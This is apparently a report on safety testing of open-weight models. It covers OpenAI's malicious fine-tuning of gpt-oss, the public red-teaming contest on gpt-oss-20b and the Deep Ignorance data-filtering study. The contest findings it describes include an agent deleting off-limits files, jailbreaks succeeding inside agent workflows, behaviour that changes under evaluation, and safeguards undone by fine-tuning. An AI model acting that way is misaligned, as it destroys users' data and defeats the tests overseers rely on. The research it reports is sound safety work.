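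The safety gap covers only the effect of removing a model's safeguards. An attacker can also train the model to become more capable, and OpenAI's researchers tried both.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI asked whether someone could train gpt-oss-120b to reach the level of danger it calls High in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model's abilities call for extra protection. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The issue was pressing because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology.

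Wallace and colleagues studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out the framework's remaining area, AI systems that improve AI, because they judged that no model was close to High there. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

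The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to do better at biology with a web browser and another to do better at breaking into computers. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match. They published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights private.

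For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, they also used three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The version of o3 in the biology tests does not refuse requests, which simulates an attacker who has bypassed o3's safeguards. The table gives the results of OpenAI's four main biology tests.

| Test | Task | Expert mark, and whether modified gpt-oss reached it | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
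|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80%, no | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54%, no | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20%, yes | Lower | No clear difference from any of them |
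| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4%, no | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The results on Gryphon Free Response show why OpenAI ran a worst-case test. The released model scores zero because it refuses every question, but after modification it scored above the experts' mark of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown only the refusals. The model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

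The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge means little. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and o3 is ahead on this test too in the model card's results for the released version. Some of the Wallace team's margins of error are also several points wide.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser, but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without them in the main biology tests. An attacker could give those models the same advantages, so their worst-case scores would be higher than OpenAI recorded. On most of the tests, at least one other open model scored as well as, or nearly as well as, the released gpt-oss did without a browser.

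### The hacking results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require exploiting a weakness in a program to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on a separate set at professional level. The score is the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. This measure is lenient, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts.

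Even so, the improvement from training was within the margin of error, and the modified model finished three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimate, by extending the curve, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to score 75%. An attacker searching for weaknesses in code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

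The researchers also used five simulated computer networks, where a model must link several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them without help. The models usually failed because they misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled their tools, or gave up on promising approaches. Practice at hacking did little to correct these general weaknesses. The result therefore depends heavily on how well mid-2025 models could carry out long tasks of any kind.

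### How strong the conclusion is

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but they do not think it was a significant advance. They report that the findings contributed to the decision to publish.

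The conclusion that the modified gpt-oss was below High depends mostly on a comparison with o3. The modified model did about as well as o3 or worse, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the argument holds only if that judgement was right. The tests of laboratory skill give the conclusion some separate support, since the model fell short of the experts on them.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better. They had little training data, and it did not cover every relevant skill. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have had more success by dividing a task among several AI agents. They also did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model whose biology texts OpenAI had not cut back in the same way.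 This suggests that restoring the texts would not produce a quick gain.

The claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models depends partly on timing. When testing began, OpenAI regarded DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open competitor. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Both were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer stood out. Several releases that each add little risk can still add up to a large one, so Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

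### What the reviewers saw and recommended

The reviewers were METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with risks from biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, method and tools. They also saw which tests OpenAI had run on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini and had an hour to question the researchers.

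The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

OpenAI reworded the paper to state more clearly what it assumed about attackers with few resources, how it had calculated the expert marks, and how many failures were refusals. The researchers also changed the experiments. They added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried a setup in which the model proposes several next steps in a hacking task and picks the best.

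They also added a test of troubleshooting based on unpublished procedures, so that models would not have seen the answers in training. This was evidently TroubleshootingBench, the only one of the four main biology tests on which gpt-oss clearly beat every open competitor. The reviewers' advice therefore led OpenAI to produce the result least favourable to its claim that the release added little, which is reasonable evidence that the review was more than a formality.

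OpenAI explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted it to generate several attempts and select the best in all its tests. OpenAI had done this in some of them and expected little further gain.
- They wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High, because the test is an imperfect guide to the troubleshooting that a real attacker would need. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a large gap.
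- They wanted it to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious requests.

The request about refusals concerned one of the main dangers of open weights. An attacker who can already use a closed model gains most from an open one when the closed one refuses. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refuses, which assumes that the attacker can already get around refusals. For attackers who cannot, gpt-oss would add more than the comparison suggests, although they could also use the other open models. OpenAI's reply is valid, because questions that no model refuses cannot measure the value of an answer that only one model will give, but a better set of questions might have measured it.

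OpenAI does not describe the remaining eight recommendations it declined or explain why it declined them. They were the less urgent ones, but outsiders cannot tell whether declining them was sensible.

### Review or repetition

None of the reviewers retrained the model. OpenAI defends this choice in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a November post. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large worst-case experiments. If METR or SecureBio had repeated the work with weaker tools, they would probably have produced a less dangerous model and learned little about the worst case. OpenAI thought the reviewers could contribute more by looking for mistakes in its method. According to the post, the process took several weeks, and OpenAI also shared records of the test runs.

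Secrecy also makes the experiment hard for outsiders to repeat, although the post puts more weight on resources. To repeat it exactly, they would have needed OpenAI's training system, a valuable trade secret, and would have ended up with another model built to be dangerous, which someone could steal.

Reviewers who depend on the developer's runs can notice a missing test more easily than a badly executed one. If the modified model scores 30% on a test, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model cannot do better or the researchers trained it poorly. One recommendation to OpenAI was therefore to check that its training settings gave the best performance. OpenAI reports that it consulted its own researchers and changed the settings where necessary. Those researchers may well have been the best people to ask, but nobody outside the company tested their answer.

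A second team could be useful without matching OpenAI's skill in every respect. If it scored higher than OpenAI, OpenAI would learn before publication that it had underestimated the danger, and otherwise the original estimate would stand. OpenAI is right that general machine-learning expertise is scarce outside the large companies, but biologists may have better ideas about what to teach the model. Their suggestions on laboratory procedures were among those OpenAI adopted.

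SecureBio also provided a partial outside check on the biology results. It tested OpenAI's modified model with standard tests, longer design tasks and hands-on attempts to misuse it, and found that the model generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3. On four automated tests that OpenAI and SecureBio ran together, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This outside evidence shows a modest advance over the leading open model of a few weeks earlier. SecureBio finished before it could include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so the claim that these newer competitors had already caught up rests on OpenAI's comparisons alone.

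OpenAI reports no equivalent outside test of the modified hacking model. The pre-release audits that UK AISI's researchers recommend, which include harmful fine-tuning, would go further. Most universities and non-profits could not afford a budget of several million dollars, but a government could. Developers could also run the experiments on their own computers, let reviewers choose some of the training data and settings, and give them the full records. This would give reviewers some control while protecting the training system and the dangerous weights.

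### Contracts, payment and publication

OpenAI calls its reviewers third-party assessors, but it chooses them and agrees with them on the work. It offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and reports that some decline. Payment never depends on the findings. These arrangements make the work closer to second-party evaluation.

Assessors also sign confidentiality agreements. Sample terms that OpenAI published with the post require its written approval before an assessor publishes research. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. The terms treat results from unreleased models, including unreleased versions of a model, as confidential. If the same terms covered the gpt-oss review, the reviewers would need permission to publish what they learned from the modified versions, which remain private, even though anyone can publish tests of the released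 model.

A company has good reasons to check such a publication, since details of how a model became more dangerous could help an attacker, but the power to check it would also let the company hold back criticism. OpenAI has allowed assessors to publish before, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1. For gpt-oss, the public account of what the reviewers recommended comes from OpenAI. The reviewers could have published a short statement of their own saying whether they agreed with the conclusion, without revealing anything about the method.

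Once the weights were public, anyone with enough money could repeat the experiment without OpenAI's permission. On the day of release, OpenAI also opened a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, too late for any finding to prevent the release.

### How common worst-case tests are

Despite its weaknesses, OpenAI's test went well beyond what other developers had reported. Dombrowski and colleagues looked at the leading open models in 2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief test of refusals for Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

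A larger survey found much the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still rely on evaluation practices that were designed mainly for closed models and do not account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for those risks and review 37 families of open-weight models (groups of related models from one developer) released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met the standards for all four approaches, and most met none.

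RAND published its proposal in May 2026, after all these models had come out, so the developers were not breaking an agreed rule, although they could have read OpenAI's method from August 2025. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one, and a small developer with a weak model has less reason to spend heavily on dangerous-capability tests. Stephen Casper worked on both the RAND review and the earlier paper on open technical problems, so the two are not entirely independent. Still, the result is so lopsided that a somewhat more lenient standard would probably not change the conclusion.

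Cost explains some of the shortfall, as it does for other shared safety tests. A developer that runs a worst-case test also risks finding a reason not to release the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the level of effort on how the model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one that only equals them would need standard tests and shared safety guidance. The framework also observes that most current evaluations, unlike OpenAI's, do not systematically compare a new model with those already available.

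This would spare developers of weaker models unnecessary expense, but the reference point changes as the best closed models improve. If those models can already help a novice create a biological threat, an open model that equals them may be too dangerous to publish, because people can remove its safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and decided whether the model had passed.

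The comparison with o3 is also out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the leading open models of late 2026 have almost certainly passed it, and a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it is less capable than o3.

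The findings on hacking need the most caution. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's comparison could complete a simulated network attack unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The tasks are different, so comparing these results does not show how much models improved. But Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

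## The public red-teaming contest on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, the day it published the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI invited the public to look for faults in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and offered $500,000 in prizes. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. OpenAI's pre-release study had concentrated on biology and hacking, while the contest dealt with less familiar failures, such as lying to reach a goal or behaving differently during a test. OpenAI promised in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) to publish a report after the contest and to turn the findings it had confirmed into a public data set for evaluating models.

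### Rules, judges and entrants

Entrants had three weeks. According to Turkmenportal (2025), a regional news site, each team could have up to five members and submit one entry, and the ten best teams would receive $50,000 each. An entry could contain up to five findings. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) lists the suggested topics, which included deception, sabotage, tool misuse, data leaks, hidden motivations (goals other than those the model was trained to pursue) and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task. OpenAI also asked about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

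According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, an event listing, the rules asked teams for a separate data file for each finding, in a format that other people's software could read, and a write-up of their strategy, tools and lessons. Teams could also add a notebook of code that repeated their experiments. OpenAI made reproducibility a scoring criterion, along with severity, breadth of harm and novelty, whereas the OLMo judges at DEF CON had spent much of their time explaining that one bad answer proved little. The judges for the gpt-oss-20b contest came from OpenAI and other AI laboratories.

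MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a machine-learning centre in Munich, reports that more than 5,900 people took part and produced just over 600 entries. Teams had at most five people, so 600 entries account for no more than 3,000 participants, and roughly half, probably more, submitted nothing. The judges could have faced some 3,000 findings and were scheduled to have 16 days to review them. Nils Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the online workshop that ended the contest in October, notes that the judges were volunteers. Fifteen teams presented at the workshop, after talks by researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

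### Deleting files to reach a target

One finding required no attack on the model's safeguards. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-20b a folder of ten files and a target number to delete. Three of the files were important and off limits. The researchers ran the task ten times with each of three arrangements of file names.

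When the important files came first in alphabetical order, the model deleted one of them in one run out of ten. When they came last, it deleted all ten files every time. When the names were shuffled, it deleted at least one important file in every run. The paper's headline figure of risky behaviour in about 70% of cases matches the average of these three results. Ten runs is a small sample, but the difference between one run in ten and ten in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

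The dangerous behaviour disappeared when the researchers asked the model to delete "most" of the files instead of a percentage. They conclude that the model fixates on numbers. But seven of the ten files were expendable, so the model could delete most of them without breaking the rule, whereas it could not delete 90%, the figure in the paper's example. The model may therefore have been choosing badly between two conflicting instructions. Testing a target of 60%, which the model could meet safely, would help to separate the two explanations. Neither explains why the order of the names mattered so much, or why the model sometimes deleted more than 90%. Either way, the result is worrying for someone who asks an AI agent to free up disk space.

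### Wrong answers in Hausa

*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) tested the model in Hausa, a language with more than 100 million speakers in West and Central Africa. Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning developers have little Hausa text for training. The model presented a common insecticide and a common rat poison as good for human health. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the substances as toxic and the rest did not know them.

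The paper attributes the failure to too little safety training in such languages, and to a form of reward hacking in which the model favours fluent Hausa over accuracy. Its examples suggest a simpler cause. The model described the rat poison as a kind of locust and the insecticide as moringa leaves, so it had apparently not learned the words. The prompts were also about the substances' health benefits, which invited a favourable answer. Refusal training cannot make a model warn users about a poison it does not recognise. The remedy would then be to improve the model's Hausa and train it to admit when it does not know something.

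The finding depends on the model being less safe in Hausa than in English, which is plausible but untested because Inuwa-Dutse did not ask it the same questions in English. Inuwa-Dutse reports that the failure was fully consistent across runs but does not give the number of runs, and the severity score of 8 out of 10 is the author's own. Despite these limitations, the answers are still dangerous to a Hausa speaker who trusts them.

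### Faults that appear in agents

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of a model on its own predict how it behaves as an agent, which uses tools and works through a task in many steps. They built an assistant from six cooperating agents to analyse a shop's sales, and recorded 29 points at which it called gpt-oss-20b. They could then insert a harmful request at any of those points.

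The researchers began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. An automated jailbreak method got 15 of them past the model when it was tested alone. When the researchers inserted these 15 successful prompts into the agent's work as user messages, the prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 87% depending on where they were inserted. The researchers also tried 15 of the requests that had failed on the model alone, and some of these succeeded inside the agent.

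The variation between points is good evidence that context matters. The other comparisons are weaker. The team chose the 15 prompts because each had worked once, so some of the fall to 57% could come from prompts that would have failed on a second try even if nothing else had changed. The attack also had more chances against the agent, with 29 places to try and five rounds of refinement instead of four. To show that a fault exists only in agents, the team would need to give the attack as many chances against the model on its own. They also set the model to its lowest level of reasoning, which may have weakened its refusals.

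The judges chose the work as one of the ten winners. Holistic AI (2025), which sells AI governance software and entered jointly with University College London, announced the $50,000 award and said it was building this kind of testing into its product.

### Sandbagging and a reversed result

A model that sandbags makes capability tests unreliable, because a low score no longer shows that an ability is missing. Durner received an honourable mention for work on this problem, which the judges called "particularly interesting". He found that gpt-oss-20b behaved inconsistently depending on whether it appeared to be under evaluation, but his account gives no figures for the effect. He also found that results differed greatly between hosting companies and between runs, which seemed to make definite conclusions about gpt-oss hard to reach. An effect of testing has to be larger than this background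 variation to be strong evidence about the model.

Durner later corrected a different part of his entry, an experiment in which the model received documents along with the user's question. The chart in his contest write-up showed how changing the prompt affected the share of requests the model did not refuse. He had compared the new prompt with the wrong baseline, so the chart showed the change in the wrong direction.

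Suppose, for example, that the model complied with 40% of requests before the change and 30% after it. The change made the model safer by 10 points. But if the researcher takes a 20% figure from another experiment as the starting point, the same result looks like a loss of 10 points. Repeating only the final measurement would not reveal the mistake, because the 30% is correct.

Durner announced the correction himself, after the awards, and said he would release the exact prompts, random seeds and code. He also used GPT-5 to suggest statistical methods, and then dropped several findings that had looked convincing. The judges had a little over two weeks to read the entries, so an honourable mention or a prize is a sign that a finding is interesting, but someone still has to rerun the experiments to check that every chart is right.

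### What open weights added

OpenAI built gpt-oss-20b to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many desktop computers have, so entrants could keep their own copy and rerun their tests on it. This is useful because hosting companies may run the weights with different software and settings, and a tester who rents the model can't always tell which. Durner, who had this problem with hosting companies, ran some of his experiments on his own hardware.

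A copy of the model file is not enough to repeat a result. Lin and colleagues noticed that the model's behaviour seemed to depend on how many prompts their machine processed at once and on the date written in the prompt. They did not have time to investigate either effect before the deadline.

Access to the weights also allowed a more thorough search for harmful answers. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and an ordinary test follows one path through these choices. Lin and colleagues used a program that explores many paths and looks for harmful answers above a set probability. In ordinary tests on 30 plain harmful requests, the model gave no harmful answers, but the search found one for two of the requests (6.7%). With one publicly known jailbreak, ordinary sampling produced harmful answers to 23.3% of requests, while the search found at least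 one for 73.3%. The search figures don't measure how often a user would see a harmful answer, but they show that a model can pass a test on its first answer and still have a harmful answer above the set probability.

At the workshop, Charles Ye and Jasmine C. used the model's internal states to study why their jailbreak worked. According to Durner, the jailbreak also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

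| Finding | What the testers used | Possible on a closed service? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers in Hausa | OpenAI's public demonstration website | Yes |
| Deleting important files | Ordinary prompts and simple tools | Yes |
| Inconsistent behaviour under evaluation | Prompts repeated under controlled settings | Partly, since the provider controls the settings |
| Failures inside agents | Messages inserted into an agent's work | Often |
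| Reasoning that repeats forever | Control over how the model picks each word | Seldom |
| Jailbreaks that alter the model's raw input | Control over formatting that a service normally adds | Seldom |
| Why a jailbreak works | The model's internal states | No |

The model repeated itself endlessly on 162 of 200 prompts when Lin and colleagues set it to always choose the most probable next word. Few people run it that way, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use, but it is useful to anyone choosing settings for a local copy.

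The findings about Hausa and deleted files, which have the most obvious consequences for ordinary users, did not require access to the weights. Inuwa-Dutse understood the rules to require using the demonstration website, although other entrants ran the model themselves. Open weights matter here mainly because anyone can check these results years later on the same model.

### What became of the findings

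At least four of the teams' entries became papers or technical reports, including one on weaknesses in reasoning-based safeguards by Shuo Chen's team in Munich, which finished in the top 20. Wicaksono and colleagues also put the record of their agent's 29 steps online, with a demonstration of the tool they used to study it. Lin and colleagues posted a long appendix of experimental details.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the report or the evaluation data set it promised. It may have used the findings internally, or published some of them without mentioning the contest. The data set would have been more valuable than the report. Without it, anyone who wants to test another model against the contest's discoveries has to go through hundreds of entries and decide which are sound, which the judges had already partly done. Several developers might repeat that work, or none might do it.

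Other researchers have also tested the model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) took gpt-oss-20b as its main target, partly because people can run it locally. Researchers can do this kind of testing without a contest because the weights are public.

A much cheaper contest shows that organisers can turn entries into a benchmark. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes and attracted 42,329 attacks from 320 participants. The organisers evaluated the attacks and built a benchmark that includes work from 307 of the participants. Single attacks are easier to sort than the long reports in OpenAI's contest, but Zindi's organisers also planned for a shared test set and produced one within about six weeks of the closing date.

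It is also hard to find any repair to gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the next release in the family, which came out on 29 October. The new models label content according to a policy the user supplies, so a company could use them to filter another model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI credits feedback from the open-source community in general terms. A filter might catch some of the harmful answers that entrants obtained, but it would not fill gaps in gpt-oss-20b's Hausa vocabulary, such as the word for rat poison.

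### Testing after an irreversible release

Two days after the contest opened, Jen Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, welcomed the invitation to outsiders but raised several objections in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025). One was that OpenAI had given up the power to enforce safeguards or withdraw access if the model caused harm.

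In OpenAI's defence, it had tested a more capable model before the release for the worst risks it could identify. Thousands of people could not have run their own copies of an unreleased model. The failures entrants reported are serious for some users, but they are not obviously a reason never to publish a model of this size.

This defence is stronger for experiments that needed the weights than for those that needed only prompts. OpenAI could have let people test the model on a website for a few weeks, in Hausa or on tasks such as managing files, and published the weights after dealing with the results. The research on internal states could have followed. A preview would have delayed the release and given competitors an early look at the model, but OpenAI could have corrected some faults before anyone downloaded the model.

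OpenAI did not face this choice with its closed models. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in September, asked for a single prompt that could defeat GPT-5's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI considered their experience in red teaming, security or the relevant sciences. Although GPT-5 was already released, OpenAI could strengthen the safeguards for every user as soon as someone broke them, but that control came with a smaller and more selectively chosen group of testers.

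### Novelty and the choice of topics

Weedon also questioned the emphasis on previously unreported problems. OpenAI had not said clearly which faults it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. She feared that the search for unusual failures would draw attention away from persistent ones, including poor performance in many languages. She wanted OpenAI to explain which findings it would act on and why.

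Severity and breadth of harm were also criteria, so a dangerous finding could still score well. Rewarding novelty also makes sense, because if a contest pays for familiar faults, hundreds of teams will submit the same ones, as happened with the jailbreaks at DEF CON. But a familiar fault can do more damage than a new one. Inuwa-Dutse's entry illustrates the problem, with self-assigned scores of 8 out of 10 for severity and 6 for novelty. A separate prize for measuring known faults would have let teams study how common such answers are, and in which languages, without having to present them as a discovery.

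The way the list of topics was framed may also have influenced the findings. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions, such as length, examples and definitions of harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in nine ways each and gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker. In 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, instructions that named a broad area of harm or one precise harm led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions.

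The study supports the general point that organisers partly decide what a red-teaming exercise will find. It doesn't show what OpenAI's human entrants overlooked, because the attacker was a program and the study measured how often attacks succeeded. The Hausa paper offers a hint of the organisers' influence. Reward hacking was on OpenAI's list, and the paper calls its main result "linguistic reward hacking", although it seems closer to a vocabulary failure.

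### Prizes as a way to pay for tests

A company pays the testers it hires whether or not they find anything, but contest entrants risk earning nothing for their work. OpenAI awarded prize money to ten of more than 600 teams. Durner's honourable mention brought him recognition and some merchandise.

The prize fund works out to about $833 for each of 600 entries. At $50 an hour, that would cover less than 17 hours of a team's combined work. The experiments described above must have taken far longer, so universities, employers and the entrants themselves paid for much of the testing. This favours people who can afford to work unpaid. A hospital safety officer in Kano might know more than anyone at a laboratory about dangerous advice in Hausa, but could hardly take three weeks off for a one-in-sixty chance of a prize.

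Entrants knew the odds and had other reasons to take part. Durner valued what he learned about running models and analysing results, academics gained papers, and Holistic AI gained publicity. Prizes also suit a search where the sponsor can't predict who will succeed, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have hired all these people in advance. Even so, it could have divided the same $500,000 differently. For example, $100,000 in grants of $1,000 would have supported 100 teams at the start and left enough for ten prizes of $40,000.

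A prize fund solves part of the free-rider problem described earlier, because one sponsor pays and everyone can use the results, provided somebody checks and publishes them. Checking 600 reports takes a lot of work, and OpenAI's contest relied on volunteers for that too.

### The contest on 22 unnamed models

A few months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, had run a very different contest. For about a month in March and April 2025, participants attacked 22 models, closed and open, without knowing which was which. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and participants tried to make them carry out 44 harmful behaviours set by the organisers, such as revealing secrets or taking forbidden actions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. Gray Swan paid $171,800 to 161 people, with funds from UK AISI, OpenAI,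 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories.

Fixed targets made judging far easier. Software decided most cases, and UK AISI's staff reviewed the appeals by hand. Using the same targets for every model also allowed comparisons, which OpenAI's contest could not provide because it tested only one model. Attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 6.49% of chats with the least resistant, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking is rough, because participants chose their own attacks and two of the models joined late. But fixed targets gave participants little reason to report other kinds of failure.

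Hiding the names kept participants from favouring or avoiding particular companies, and it may have persuaded more laboratories to take part. Gray Swan identified 15 of the models afterwards, but the laboratories asked it to keep the other seven anonymous. Attacks succeeded in 2.99% to 4.64% of chats with those seven, and their users cannot know that the figures apply to the models they use.

In return for their contributions, the sponsoring laboratories each received the full set of attacks, a large, checked collection they could use to test their next models. Economists call something like this a club good, which members can share without using it up but can keep others from using. The entrants to OpenAI's contest made more of their evidence public, but nobody has assembled it into a test that a developer could run as is.

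## Models built for safety research: the Deep Ignorance release

Entrants in OpenAI's contest could see what gpt-oss-20b did wrong but seldom why, partly because OpenAI had not published the training data or a version trained differently for comparison. In August 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies and publishes language models, released a set of models built for such comparisons. With UK AISI and the University of Oxford, it had tested whether filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data makes the model harder to misuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the missing knowledge was much harder to restore than knowledge hidden by other safeguards. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

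### How the filter chose what to remove

The researchers began with about 410 million English web documents, which supplied 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first stage of training. A second stage added 50 billion tokens, with more scientific and instructional text.

The filter first searched each document for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on the unwanted subject, such as "pathogen", and kept documents with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this check, which takes little computing because it only matches text. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep ordinary biology that used the same vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

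The strong filter discarded every flagged document without using the classifier, removing 8.42% of all documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Both filters removed harmless biology text because the researchers preferred that to missing dangerous text. The researchers repeated some documents when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

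### What the models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

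The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives the scores below, in percent. Random guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Model, each with 6.9 billion weights | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
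| Strong filter, then milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |

With the options hidden, the strong filter reduced the model's score to chance level. With the options shown, the same model scored 10.4 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. EleutherAI describes its best results as "near-random", which is accurate only for the test with hidden options. Some of the 10.4 points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

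Filtering had little effect on general ability. The small rise in one filtered model comes almost entirely from a test that involves guessing the last word of a passage, and the set has only one model per setting, so differences of a point or two may be chance. All the models are weak for their size. A stronger model used in medical research would have more knowledge of advanced biology to lose, and these tests can't show how much filtering would harm its performance.

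Researchers apply the safeguards in the last row to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal processing when the unwanted subject comes up. In latent adversarial training, researchers disturb the model's internal states to provoke unwanted answers and train it to resist giving them. Before any tampering, the two methods together did at least as well as filtering on both biology tests.

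### Restoring the knowledge

The order changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, in up to 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model reads a small batch of text. Experts had drawn the test questions from papers of this kind, so the attack directly targeted the tested knowledge. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking lost its effect after a little of this training. It also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, although the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold.

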